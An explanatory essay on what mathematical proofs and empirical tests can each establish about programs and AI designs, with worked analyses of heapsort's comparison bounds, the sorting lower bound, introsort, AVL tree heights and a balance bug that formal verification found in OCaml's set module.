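# Judging AI designs by mathematical proof before they run, compared with testing them

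## What proofs and tests can tell us about a program

Computer scientists can find out how a program will behave in two ways: by running it on some inputs or by reasoning mathematically from its text. Mathematical reasoning works so well for many ordinary algorithms that textbooks state the running time of a sorting routine such as heapsort as a theorem. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly run them on a set of tasks and count the successes. People still disagree about whether anyone can know in a comparable way that an AI design will work before running it, and part of the disagreement is about what "know" means.

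Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, argued in 2008 that people can form a rather good idea of which designs will work before testing them. He saw the habit of believing nothing until after the test as a guard against human carelessness and wishful thinking, not as a limit on what reasoning can achieve. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers played much weaker chess than Kasparov and could not have predicted its moves, but they had grounds to expect good ones because they had built it to search for winning positions. Yudkowsky also argued that if an engineer tests four promising designs and keeps the best, testing contributes at most two bits of information, since choosing one out of four carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The engineer's earlier thinking must account for whatever else separates a working design from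 the enormous number of useless ones.

One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that a car designer can reason about an unbuilt car only because other people have already tested the materials for tensile strength, melting point and toxicity, and have checked the accuracy of wind-tunnel simulations. On this view, his two bits cover only the last test, and what he counted as thought includes the results of many earlier tests. Another reader distinguished knowing from having a good idea, and added that engineers also test to find out whether their best attempt is good enough to trust, which they cannot learn from a ranking of four candidates.

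Both replies carry weight against engineering judgement, but less against a mathematical proof about a program, because a program follows rules that people wrote down and don't have to discover by experiment. An *advance guarantee* is a statement about how a program will behave that someone proves before running it. An *empirical test* means running a system on chosen inputs and drawing conclusions from what it does.

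### Basic terms

A search for one name in an unsorted list is enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A finite list of exact instructions that turns an input into an output | Compare the wanted name with each name from the top, until one matches or the list ends |
| Input size | A number, usually written n, for how large the input is | A list of 1,000 names has n = 1,000 |
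| Cost model | The rule for what counts as one step | One comparison of two names is one step; everything else is free |
| Worst case | The largest cost over all inputs of a given size | n comparisons, when the name is last or missing |
| Big-O notation | An upper limit on how fast a cost grows with n, ignoring constant factors | The search is O(n): its worst-case cost grows no faster than the list |
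| Specification | A precise statement of the property a program should have | Return the position of the first match, or report that there is none |
| Formal verification | Proving that a program meets its specification, usually with a computer checking the proof | A proof that the search meets the specification above for every list |

A cost f(n) is O(g(n)) if there are fixed numbers c and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. For example, a cost of 3n + 5 steps is O(n) because 3n + 5 ≤ 4n for every n ≥ 5. The notation leaves out the size of c. Converting a count of comparisons into seconds also requires measuring how long one comparison takes on a particular machine.

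Suppose a programmer runs the name search on fifty lists and gets the right answer each time. These tests show that the search worked on those lists and on that machine. A proof can show that the search returns the right answer for every list, including lists nobody has tried, provided that the machine matches the model used in the proof. The test results don't depend on that assumption, because the tests ran on the real machine, with whatever faults it has.

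### How far testing can reach

A program that takes two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years on one computer, or about ten trillion years on a billion computers working in parallel.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the same calculation for a machine at his university, whose circuits multiplied pairs of 27-bit integers. There were 2⁵⁴ pairs, and each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so checking them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A thousand modern processors, each doing a billion multiplications a second, would finish in about five hours. But today's 64-bit multipliers have 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, which is still far too many to check.

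Dijkstra observed that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of all possible multiplications in its working life, yet its users want it to get every one right because they cannot know in advance which ones they will ask for. A tester who treats the device as a black box can only sample, and the sample may miss an entire class of critical cases. This led to his best-known remark, that program testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He thought people should instead reason from the structure of the mechanism.

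Dijkstra also wanted high confidence in each part of a program because the chance that the whole is correct falls quickly as the number of parts grows. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly pᴺ. When each component has a 99% chance of being correct, a program with 100 components has about a 37% chance, and one with 1,000 has about 4 chances in 100,000.

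Taken literally, the remark that testing cannot show the absence of bugs is too strong. Hillel Wayne, a writer on formal methods, collects the exceptions in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. A function with few enough possible inputs can be tested on all of them. One that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion, which a fast computer can work through in seconds. A programmer can also test every input in a limited range, such as the roughly 7.3 million dates within 10,000 years of today. Proof can also reduce the number of tests needed. If someone proves that a function which is right for one member of a class of inputs is right for all of them, one test per class is enough.

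Sampling also supports statistical conclusions. If a program passes n tests on inputs drawn independently at random, one can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 in n such inputs. After a million passes, that limit is about three in a million, but with 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, the program could still fail on some 10³³ of them. The estimate holds only if later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs.

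An AI system that learns from data may also have seen the test during training. Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, borrows a precaution from commercial data science, where modellers fit a forecast to data from before a certain date and test it on data from after. He suggests giving an AI system the research that preceded the Bitcoin white paper, with nothing later in its training data, and seeing whether it can produce equivalent work. A good result would be harder to attribute to memory, though it would cover only one paper.

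### What a proof needs

Dijkstra illustrates a correctness proof with a short program that finds the remainder when a whole number a is divided by a positive whole number d. The program starts with two variables, r = a and s = d, and doubles s until it is larger than r. It then halves s until it is back at d, and after each halving it subtracts s from r if s is no larger than r. With a = 23 and d = 5, s doubles to 10, 20 and then 40. The first halving gives s = 20, which the program subtracts from 23, leaving r = 3. The next two values of s, 10 and 5, are both larger than 3, so r stays at 3, the correct remainder.

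That run tests one pair of numbers. To cover all pairs, Dijkstra looked for invariants, which are statements that stay true however often the loops repeat. One is that r differs from a by a multiple of d. This is true at the start, when r equals a, and it stays true because the program changes r only by subtracting s, which is always d times a power of two.

The other invariant, 0 ≤ r < s, holds when the doubling stops. Halving s weakens it to 0 ≤ r < 2s. If the new s is no larger than r, the program subtracts it from r, which leaves r at least 0 and less than s. If the new s is larger than r, r is already in that range, so the invariant holds again at the end of the round in both cases. After as many halvings as there were doublings, s = d and the program stops. At that point r is at least 0, less than d, and differs from a by a multiple of d, and the remainder is by definition the only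 such number. This short argument holds for infinitely many pairs.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic on whole numbers up to 2a, because s can climb that high. Real machines have a largest integer, and if 2a exceeds it, the program may give a wrong answer even though the proof is correct. Dijkstra advised writing down, from the beginning, every property of the machine that the proof uses. He had learned this from his own mistake. When he and his colleagues implemented the programming language ALGOL 60, they decided to treat two numbers as equal even if they differed in the last digit. A programmer who knew that a = b and b = c could no longer conclude that a = c, and the team soon reversed the decision.

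A proof can also mislead because, as Wayne argues, it shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. He also describes a small function that should return the item just before a given item x in a list. It fails when x comes first, a case that a tester may forget to try. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, flagged the fault immediately.

Wayne then changed the function to return the last item of the list when x comes first, and rewrote the specification to match. Dafny now reported a possible error for an empty list, though the list could not be empty at that point in the program. The new specification was also faulty. For the list a, r, x, r the function correctly returns r, but the specification required x to come first whenever the answer equalled the last item. Dafny did not verify the program, and Wayne understood why only while checking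 his article for mistakes.

He concludes that tests miss bugs but raise no false alarms, while verifiers raise false alarms but catch every bug that the specification covers. He also thinks testing is more robust, because a little testing may find a real bug, while a half-finished proof takes far more work and yields very little. After proving a simple search loop correct, Dijkstra admitted that the length of the proof infuriated him, and he did not suggest that programmers write such a proof for every loop.

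### Evaluating general AI

A remainder can be specified in one line, but general intelligence, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, has no agreed definition on which to base a specification. Researchers have therefore had to look for other ways to judge systems meant to have it. In *The Evaluation of AGI Systems*, Wang (2010) surveyed the methods in use for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divided them into empirical comparison with human intelligence and theoretical analysis of a model's assumptions and implications. Wang argued for combining the two.

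"Empirical" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of computer science, where a match between two chess programs is an empirical test even though no human plays. "Theoretical" has a looser meaning, since an analysis of assumptions counts as theoretical even if it doesn't end in a theorem.

Testing and theoretical analysis are worth combining because they have different weaknesses. Hawkins points out that anyone comparing machines with people must first choose the tasks, and that some theory of intelligence always guides the choice. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) explicitly takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on human test scores. A different theory would have produced a different test. In theoretical analysis, a system can perfectly satisfy a principle that is a poor account of intelligence.

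In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Wang explains how he would use theory and testing to compare versions of his own system, NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a program meant to adapt while short of knowledge and computing resources. He thinks theory can settle some comparisons. Other things being equal, a version with a richer internal language, more rules of inference or more input and output channels counts as more intelligent, since it can deal with its environment in more complicated ways. How well a version manages its time and memory is harder to judge. Theory can decide those design choices that do not depend on particular tasks, but the others need practical tests on varied problems. He thinks each test adds evidence but none settles the matter, because any selection of problems introduces a bias.

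These theoretical comparisons assume Wang's definition of intelligence, which is roughly adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. The assumption causes no difficulty within NARS, but Wang holds that no common measurement is meaningful between systems built on very different ideas of intelligence. So his argument that a richer internal language makes NARS more intelligent gives no reason to rank it above a program designed to imitate human conversation.

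## How heapsort's running time is proved in advance

By contrast, everyone agrees that a sorted list has the same items as before, arranged so that no item comes after a larger one. A natural way to measure the work is to count how many times the program compares two items. People can therefore study the running time with pencil and paper.

Heapsort is a good first case because part of its analysis takes a few lines, while other parts took decades to work out. J. W. J. Williams introduced the algorithm in 1964, and Robert Floyd published a faster way to do its first phase later that year. Vitányi (2009), in *Analysis of Sorting Algorithms by Kolmogorov Complexity (A Survey)*, says heapsort is widely used partly because its running time has a guaranteed limit and partly because it needs no memory beyond the list itself.

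### The algorithm on seven numbers

A heap is a list that a program treats as a tree. The first item is the top of the tree, and the item at position i has children at positions 2i and 2i + 1, if the list extends that far. For example, the third item's children are the sixth and seventh items. The list is a heap if no item is smaller than either of its children. The largest item is then at the top, though the others need not be in order.

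Heapsort relies on one operation, called sifting, which moves an item down the tree until it is no smaller than its children. The program compares the item's two children with each other and then compares the larger child with the item. If the child is larger, the program swaps the two and repeats the procedure one level down. Each level requires two comparisons, or one if the item has only one child.

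In the first phase, the program turns the list into a heap by sifting down every item that has children, from the last such item back to the top. In the second phase, it swaps the top item with the last item in the heap, which puts the largest item in its final place and shortens the heap by one. It then sifts the new top item down, which brings the next largest to the top, and repeats both steps until one item is left in the heap.

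Here is the whole run for the list 1, 4, 2, 5, 6, 3, 7.

| Step | Heap, or list being made into one | Sorted part | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 4 2 5 6 3 7 | | |
| Sift the 2 | 1 4 7 5 6 3 2 | | 2 |
| Sift the 4 | 1 6 7 5 4 3 2 | | 2 |
| Sift the 1 | 7 6 3 5 4 1 2 | | 4 |
| Remove the 7 | 6 5 3 2 4 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Remove the 6 | 5 4 3 2 1 | 6 7 | 4 |
| Remove the 5 | 4 2 3 1 | 5 6 7 | 3 |
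| Remove the 4 | 3 2 1 | 4 5 6 7 | 2 |
| Remove the 3 | 2 1 | 3 4 5 6 7 | 1 |
| Remove the 2 | 1 | 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 0 |

When the program sifts the 1, it compares 6 with 7 and then 1 with 7, and swaps the 1 and the 7. One level down it compares 3 with 2 and then 1 with 3, and swaps again. Building the heap takes 8 comparisons and emptying it takes 14, so the total is 22.

An invariant of the kind Dijkstra used proves that the result is always sorted. After every removal, the items outside the heap are the largest ones, in increasing order, and the items inside still form a heap. When only one item is left in the heap, the whole list is sorted.

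### Counting the comparisons

If every level of the tree is full, about half the items are on the bottom level and cannot sink. About a quarter are one level up and can sink by one level, an eighth can sink by two, and so on. The items can therefore sink by at most n × (1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …) levels in total. The sum in brackets is 1, and sinking one level takes two comparisons, so building the heap takes fewer than 2n comparisons.

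Kruskal and Weixelbaum (1979), in *A Worst Case Analysis of Heapsort*, found the exact worst case for such trees, which is 2n − 2 log₂(n + 1). For n = 7 this gives 14 − 6 = 8, the number in the table. Paparrizos (2013), in *A Tight Bound on the Worst-Case Number of Comparisons*, extended the result to lists of every length. The maximum is 2n, minus twice the number of 1s in the binary form of n, minus the number of 0s after the last 1. Seven is 111 in binary, which again gives 8. The binary form of a million has seven 1s and ends in six 0s, so building a heap of a million items takes at most 1,999,980 comparisons. The average is only a little lower, about 1.88 comparisons per item according to *QuickHeapsort* (2012).

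Emptying the heap takes more comparisons than building it. Each level of the tree can hold twice as many items as the one above, so an item at the top of a heap of n items can sink by at most log₂ n levels. At two comparisons per level, each removal takes at most 2 log₂ n comparisons, and n removals take at most 2n log₂ n. Adding the 2n for building, heapsort takes at most 2n log₂ n + 2n comparisons.

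For a million items, log₂ n is about 19.93, and the limit is about 42 million. This is slightly higher than the true worst case, because the heap shrinks as the program empties it and items sink only by whole levels. In *A Complete Worst-Case Analysis of Heapsort with Experimental Verification of Its Results*, Suchenek (2015) proved a formula for the exact worst case at every list length, which gives 37,902,797 for a million items.

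Insertion sort, a simpler method, takes the items one at a time and moves each back past the larger items before it. In a randomly ordered list, an item moves past about half of the items before it, so sorting n items takes about n²/4 comparisons on average, or 250 billion for a million items. The worst case takes twice as many. At a hundred million comparisons a second, heapsort would sort a million items in under half a second, and insertion sort would take about 40 minutes on average.

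### Why no comparison sort can do much better

A second theorem limits all sorting programs that get information about the items only by comparing them, including programs that nobody has written yet. The argument, given in *Sorting as Gradient Flow on the Permutohedron* (2025) and elsewhere, starts by counting the orders in which a list can arrive. For n different items there are n! possible orders (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n), and the program has to rearrange each of them differently.

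Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can produce at most 2ᵏ different sequences of results. The program rearranges the items based only on these results. If two different starting orders gave the same sequence, the program would rearrange both in the same way and get at least one of them wrong. Each of the n! possible starting orders therefore needs its own sequence, so 2ᵏ must be at least n!, and k must be at least log₂(n!).

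Three items have six possible orders. Two comparisons can distinguish only four, so at least one order needs a third comparison. Seven items have 5,040 orders, and 2¹² is 4,096, so every method needs at least 13 comparisons for some input, compared with 22 for heapsort. For a million items, the lower bound is 18,488,885 comparisons. Heapsort's worst case is about twice that, so no method of sorting by comparisons could reduce it by more than about half.

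The bound is sometimes lower than the minimum number of comparisons needed, which is still unknown for most list lengths. For 12 items, log₂(n!) rounds up to 29, but in 1964 Wells showed by exhaustive computer search that the minimum is 30. Later searches found the minimum for a few more lengths, and *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022), which traces this history, added the three in its title.

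The theorem also depends on which operations it counts. Radix sort arranges whole numbers by their digits, without comparing one number with another, so the bound doesn't apply to it. For numbers of fixed length, its running time grows only in proportion to n.

### Decades of work on the average and best cases

A worst-case limit doesn't establish how long an ordinary run takes, and for heapsort that question stayed open for more than 25 years. It was easy to show that heapsort moves items about n log₂ n times in the worst case. People had long conjectured that the average was the same, but nobody could prove it. One possible shortcut was to show that all inputs require about the same number of moves, since the average would then follow from the worst case.

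Schaffer and Sedgewick (1990), in *The Best Case of Heapsort*, ruled out that shortcut by constructing heaps that need only about half as many moves, ½ n log₂ n. They got the idea from an experiment that generated and analysed hundreds of billions of heaps. In *The Analysis of Heapsort* (1991), they proved the conjecture that heapsort takes about n log₂ n moves on average.

Schaffer's doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Heapsort* (1992), also covers the number of comparisons. Williams's version makes about 2n log₂ n comparisons on average and about n log₂ n in the best case. Floyd had suggested a variant that leaves out half the comparisons on the way down. It always moves the larger child up until it reaches the bottom of the tree, then climbs back to find where the sifted item belongs. The climb tends to be short because that item came from the bottom of the heap and usually belongs near it.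 Floyd's variant makes about n log₂ n comparisons on average, close to the lower bound for any comparison sort, and about 1½ n log₂ n in the worst case.

Vitányi explains that heapsort's average running time was hard to find because it is difficult to work out how likely each possible heap is, even if all starting orders are equally likely. This gets harder each time a removal rearranges the heap. He presents a short proof by Ian Munro that avoids these probabilities by considering a single list with no pattern, meaning one that no program much shorter than the list could produce. Most lists are like this, because there are far more lists than short programs.

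Munro's proof uses the fact that heapsort can run backwards. The sorted list and a record of the path each item took as it sank are enough to reconstruct the heap and then the original list. If many items stopped well above the bottom, their paths would be short, and the record would be a short description of the list. A list without a pattern has no short description, so its items must sink, on average, to within a fixed number of levels of the bottom. Nearly all lists have no pattern, so this also holds for the average over all lists.

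Even after this work, there was confusion in print about the best case, which some authors had claimed grows only in proportion to n. Bollobás, Fenner and Frieze proved in *On the Best Case of Heapsort* (1996) that it is of order n log n and about half the worst case. This result depends on all items being different. In a list of a million identical items, every sift stops at once, and heapsort finishes after about 3 million comparisons.

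The exact worst case took longer still to find. Kruskal and Weixelbaum had found it only for lists whose length is one less than a power of two, by running heapsort backwards to produce worst-case inputs. The seven numbers in the table are one of these inputs. Suchenek's formula for all lengths came 36 years later, in a manuscript of more than 100 pages. One obstacle was that removing the top item from a worst-case heap doesn't always leave another worst-case heap, so he could not build up the worst cases one item at a time.

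Suchenek also wrote a program that generates a worst-case list of any length. Anyone can sort such a list with heapsort, count the comparisons and check the total against the formula. He regards this as an advantage of an exact result over a big-O limit, which no single run can confirm or refute because it leaves the constant factor unspecified.

### Comparisons and seconds

All these results are counts of comparisons or moves, while users of a sorting program care about seconds. Quicksort, heapsort's main rival, shows how much the two can differ. It picks one item, called the pivot, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, and then sorts each side the same way. If the pivots fall near the middle, the pieces halve in each round, and about log₂ n rounds of at most n comparisons are enough. If every pivot is the smallest or largest item left, each round removes only one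 item, and the total rises to about n²/2. For a million items that is 500 billion comparisons, about 13,000 times heapsort's worst case.

A programmer who went by worst cases alone would never use quicksort. But Musser (1997), in *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms*, reports that heapsort takes 2 to 5 times as long on most inputs. He counted several kinds of operation in C++ library versions of both algorithms. His quicksort took as its pivot the median of the first, middle and last items, which avoids the worst behaviour on lists that are already sorted. These are his figures, in millions, for random lists of 1,024,000 items:

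| Operation | Quicksort | Heapsort |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two items | 24.9 | 20.8 |
| Copying an item | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Using or changing a pointer to an item | 101.4 | 262.2 |
| Arithmetic on positions | 1.2 | 306.3 |
| Total | 145.3 | 616.5 |

Heapsort made fewer comparisons, close to the n log₂ n (20.4 million here) that theory predicts for Floyd's variant. The prediction was accurate but covered only about 3% of the operations. Heapsort also has to calculate the position of a child or parent at every level, and the usual model doesn't count that work.

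Operations of the same kind can also take very different times. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. If the data it needs is not in the cache, it has to wait for the main memory, which is called a cache miss. LaMarca and Ladner (1999), in *The Influence of Caches on the Performance of Sorting*, note that the wait had grown from 6 processor cycles on the VAX-11/780 to 120 on the AlphaServer 8400. Quicksort mostly reads neighbouring items in turn, so each miss brings in a block of items it will soon need. Heapsort jumps from position i to position 2i, which are far apart in a large list.

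LaMarca and Ladner sorted lists of 4,000 to 4,096,000 random 64-bit numbers on a DEC workstation with a two-megabyte cache. They timed each run and simulated the cache to count misses. For the longest lists, ordinary quicksort had fewer than two misses per item. They altered heapsort to suit the machine, mainly by giving each item four children instead of two and storing the four in one block of memory. The altered heapsort had less than half as many misses as the original on lists too large for the cache, and sorted the longest lists 81% faster. Part of the gain came from executing fewer instructions. They found similar improvements on four other types of computer.

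Two of their other results differ from what step counts would suggest. Radix sort executed the fewest instructions of the methods they compared, but on the longest lists a tuned quicksort was 24% faster despite executing more than three times as many. They also found that when a heap was too large for the cache, Williams's original method of building it, which adds items one at a time, was faster than Floyd's. Floyd's method has a better worst case, proportional to n instead of n log n.

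Counting cache misses can capture some of what the comparison count leaves out. LaMarca and Ladner derived formulas for the number of misses that came close to the simulated figures. But the formulas are approximations, and LaMarca and Ladner say they need to be checked by experiment. The real number of misses depends on factors outside the algorithm, such as where the operating system places the data in memory.

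### Introsort

Musser wanted quicksort's usual speed without its worst case, which can occur in practice. He described lists on which median-of-three quicksort splits off only two items per round, for a number of rounds equal to a quarter of the list's length. On one such list of 100,000 items, a standard library's quicksort took 172 seconds.

His solution, introsort, starts as quicksort and counts the splits that led to each piece. If a piece reaches a depth of 2 log₂ n, rounded down, introsort sorts it with heapsort instead. On the list of 100,000, it switched after 32 splits and took 0.83 seconds. Plain heapsort would have been somewhat faster on that list, but on almost all random lists introsort is as fast as quicksort.

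The proof that introsort takes O(n log n) time even in the worst case reuses the one for heapsort. The splits at any one depth involve at most n items in total, and the depth limit allows only about 2 log₂ n levels, so all the splitting takes O(n log n) time. The pieces left to heapsort don't overlap, so their lengths add up to at most n, and heapsort's own bound keeps the total time for sorting them to O(n log n). The proof would work with any fixed multiple of log₂ n as the depth limit. Musser chose 2 because it gave good results in practice, while a much smaller multiple would have made introsort switch to heapsort too often.

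According to *CAFS* (2026), the C++ standard library still uses introsort, with insertion sort for pieces of fewer than 16 items. Pattern-defeating quicksort, a newer relative, is 1.5 to 3 times as fast on random lists. Much of the difference comes from how modern processors predict the result of a comparison and start on the next instructions before the result is available. A wrong prediction wastes more than a dozen cycles, and in the newer algorithm fewer instructions depend on predictions. In the lower-bound argument, the most useful comparison rules out half of the remaining orders whichever way it turns out. If all the orders are equally likely, that comparison is also the hardest for a processor to predict.

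## How the search cost of AVL trees is proved, and an error the proof exposed

Many programs have to add and remove items while people keep looking things up. Finding a name in a sorted list is quick, but adding one near the front means moving almost all the others. In a linked list, where each item records only the location of the next, adding is easy but finding is slow. Knuth explains in *Balanced Trees*, a section of his textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, that a tree can make both operations fast if it keeps a good shape.

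### Search trees and sorted input

A binary search tree holds one item at each node, and each node has up to two children. Every item below a node on the left is smaller than the node's item, and every item below it on the right is larger. To find an item, the program starts at the top and compares it with the item at each node, moving left if it is smaller and right if it is larger, until it finds the item or reaches an empty place. To add a new item, the program searches for it in the same way and attaches it at the empty place where the search ends.

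The height of a tree is the number of nodes on the longest path down from the top, which is also the largest number of nodes a search can visit. A tree of height h can hold up to 2ʰ − 1 items, so a million items fit in a tree of height 20.

Whether the items end up in such a tree depends on the order they arrive in. Random order usually gives a good shape. If the items arrive sorted, each new one is larger than all the others and goes to the right of the one before. The tree becomes a chain, and a search for the last of a million items visits all million nodes. This can easily happen, for example when a program loads names from an alphabetical file.

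### The AVL rule and rotations

According to Knuth, keeping a tree in the best possible shape after every insertion seems very difficult. The Soviet mathematicians Adelson-Velsky and Landis (1962) published a compromise in *An algorithm for organization of information*. At every node, the heights of the left and right subtrees may differ by at most one, counting an empty subtree as height 0. Trees that obey this rule are called AVL trees, after their inventors' initials.

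Adding an item can break the rule, and the program then repairs the tree with a rotation. Suppose the numbers 1 to 5 have arrived in order, and the program has kept them balanced with 2 at the top. The left tree shows what happens when 6 arrives, and the right tree shows the repair.

```
    2                     4
   / \                   / \
  1   4                 2   5
     / \       →       / \   \
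    3   5             1   3   6
         \
          6
```

Before the rotation, the right subtree of 2 has height 3 and the left one has height 1. The program moves 4 to the top and makes 2 its left child. It reattaches 3, the old left child of 4, to the right of 2, because 3 lies between 2 and 4. The tree reads 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 from left to right both before and after the rotation, so every search still works. Knuth compares the change to rewriting a(bc) as (ab)c. The rotation changes only a few links, even when the subtrees are large.

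If the extra height is in the middle subtree, where the 3 was, a single rotation only moves the imbalance to the other side, so the program needs two rotations. Either way, the repaired part has the same height as before the insertion, so nothing above it needs repair. In the example, inserting 7 leads to one more rotation, which produces a perfect tree of height 3, while a plain search tree would by then be a chain of seven nodes.

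### The proof of the height bound

AVL trees can be taller than necessary, and the proof of how much taller starts from the opposite question: what is the smallest number of items, N(h), that an AVL tree of height h can have? An empty tree has height 0, so N(0) = 0, and N(1) = 1. A taller tree has an item at the top and a subtree of height h − 1. By the AVL rule, the other subtree must have a height of at least h − 2. The total is smallest when both subtrees are themselves the smallest of their heights, so

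N(h) = N(h − 1) + N(h − 2) + 1.

| Height h | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest items N(h) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 20 | 33 | 54 |
| N(h) + 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 34 | 55 |

The bottom row consists of Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. They grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. This factor, φ = (1 + √5)/2, satisfies φ² = φ + 1, so its powers follow the same rule as the row: φʰ = φʰ⁻¹ + φʰ⁻². The row starts with 1 and 2, and the powers start with 1 and 1.618, so the row is at least as large as the powers at the first two heights and, because both follow the same rule, at every later height.

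An AVL tree with n items and height h therefore satisfies n + 1 ≥ φʰ. Taking logarithms gives h ≤ log₂(n + 1) / log₂ φ, which is about 1.44 log₂(n + 1). Nipkow and Stüwe (2020), in *AVL Tree Implementation of Sets*, wrote out this argument for the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked every step.

For a million items the formula gives 28.7, so no search visits more than 28 nodes. The recurrence gives the same limit, because the smallest AVL tree of height 29 has 1,346,268 items. The best possible tree needs 20 levels, and the worst plain tree has a million.

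The average search cost was harder to find than the worst case, as it was for heapsort. Knuth could work it out only for small trees. For example, seven items can arrive in 5,040 orders and form 17 different AVL trees, and 2,160 of those orders produce the perfectly balanced one. Nobody had derived the average for large trees when he wrote, so he relied on empirical tests, which gave about 1.01 log₂ n + 0.1 comparisons to insert the nth item, or about 20 for the millionth.

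### The errors in OCaml's sets

The standard library of the programming language OCaml includes a module that stores sets in balanced trees. Its documentation, *Module Stdlib.Set*, gives logarithmic time for adding an item and for checking whether one is present. The module allows sibling subtrees to differ in height by two. Hurt (2006), in *map implementation question*, asked on the OCaml mailing list whether the same rule in the related module for maps was a minor bug. Xavier Leroy, one of OCaml's main developers, replied that it was deliberate. A looser rule makes searches longer but requires less rebalancing, and light experimentation had suggested that it was faster overall.

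The height proof still works for the looser rule. The smaller subtree can now have height h − 3, so the recurrence becomes N(h) = N(h − 1) + N(h − 3) + 1, and the height is at most about 1.81 log₂ n. A search among a million items visits at most 35 nodes. Both rules keep search time logarithmic, and Leroy needed experiments to choose between them. He also thought red-black trees, another kind of balanced tree, would probably be faster still. A programmer who had written a red-black library for OCaml replied that some of its operations were slightly faster and others slower, sometimes substantially.

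Filliâtre and Letouzey (2004), in *Functors for Proofs and Programs*, set out to verify the set module with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Coq could not verify OCaml code directly, so they translated the module by hand into Coq's language. To check for translation mistakes, they had Coq turn the translation back into OCaml automatically and compared the output with the original.

Most of the work went into finding exact specifications, because the comments in the code were brief. For example, one internal function joins two trees and an item that lies between them. Its comment described the function as taking two balanced trees and performing one step of rebalancing if necessary, but gave no limit on how far the trees' heights could differ. Filliâtre and Letouzey's specification allows a difference of at most three. It also requires the result to be either as tall as the taller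 tree or one level taller, and always one level taller if the two heights differ by two or less.

While working out these specifications, Filliâtre and Letouzey discovered that two internal functions built trees that broke the module's balance rule. The sets still contained the right elements, so a test that compared the module's answers with the expected ones would have passed. Testing would have caught the error only if someone had checked the shape of the trees or noticed that some operations were slow. The practical harm is hard to judge because they did not measure how unbalanced the trees could become.

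Leroy sent patches almost immediately, and Filliâtre and Letouzey verified the new code without trouble. This seems to be the repair Leroy (2003) listed in *OCaml test release 3.07 beta 1* as "fixed bugs causing trees to become unbalanced".

The original module has 231 lines of code. Verifying it took 532 lines of specification and 1,800 lines of proof, plus about 3,000 lines shared with two other versions of sets, one using sorted lists and one using red-black trees. The whole project took about one person-month. The verified code differs from the original in one place. Filliâtre and Letouzey found it hard to prove that the function for comparing two sets always stops, so they changed the function slightly and proved the changed version correct.

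They timed the OCaml code that Coq had extracted from the proofs, although they did not intend it to replace the library. Looking up an item took only 5% to 7% longer than in the handwritten module, but all the other operations took 3.4 to 4.6 times as long. The extracted code calculated subtree heights with integers of unlimited size, which are easier to reason about but much slower than the processor's built-in integers. Red-black trees don't store heights, and their extracted code was only 5% to 43% slower than the handwritten version. The logarithmic bound holds for both the handwritten and the extracted AVL code, despite their difference in speed.

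### Proving answers and proving cost

The faulty OCaml functions gave right answers because a search depends only on the order of the items. Nipkow and Stüwe's theorem that insertion adds the right item assumes only that the tree's items are in order, not that the tree satisfies the AVL rule. They prove in a second theorem that inserting an item into an AVL tree produces another AVL tree, with the same height or one more, and they prove the height bound in a third. A person who proved only the first theorem could truthfully call the insertion function verified, even if it never rebalanced the tree.

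Rocq's own library now keeps proofs of balance in a separate file from proofs of correct behavior. A note in *Library Coq.FSets.FSetAVL*, which descends from Filliâtre and Letouzey's work, describes the proofs of balance as "not necessary for ensuring correct operational behavior".

Guéneau, Charguéraud and Pottier give a smaller example in *A Fistful of Dollars* (2018). Binary search looks for an item in a sorted list by checking the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain it. A mistake in the last line of their version makes the program discard only the first item of the range when the wanted item can only be in the right half. The program still always gives the right answer, so it can pass a test of its answers and a proof of correctness. But if the wanted item is larger than everything in a list of a million, the search takes a million steps instead of about 20.

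AdaCore's *Proving asymptotic time complexity bounds with SPARK* (2026) criticizes the company's own user guide for SPARK, a language for verified programs. The guide explains how to prove a binary search correct but not why anyone would choose it over checking every item in turn, which would meet the same specification.

Proofs of cost can also take more human effort than proofs of correctness. In *Verified Analysis of Functional Data Structures*, Nipkow reports that Isabelle could automatically find the correctness proofs for AVL trees, red-black trees, splay trees and other kinds, but he had to prove the logarithmic bound for splay trees by hand. A splay tree rearranges itself at every search, and a single operation can be slow, so the bound applies only to the average over a sequence of operations. Nipkow later edited a textbook, *Functional Data Structures and Algorithms* (2025), in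 which Isabelle has checked all the proofs of both correctness and running time.

### Haskell's containers library

The OCaml proof exposed an error in code that people had used for years. In *Ready, Set, Verify! Applying hs-to-coq to real-world Haskell code*, Breitner, Spector-Zabusky and colleagues (2018) report proofs that exposed no such error in containers, a Haskell library that more than 4,000 published packages depend on. Its general-purpose sets use trees balanced by size instead of height. Neither subtree of a node may hold more than three times as many items as the other, unless they hold at most one item between them. Each step down the tree therefore leaves at most three quarters of the items, so the search cost is again logarithmic.

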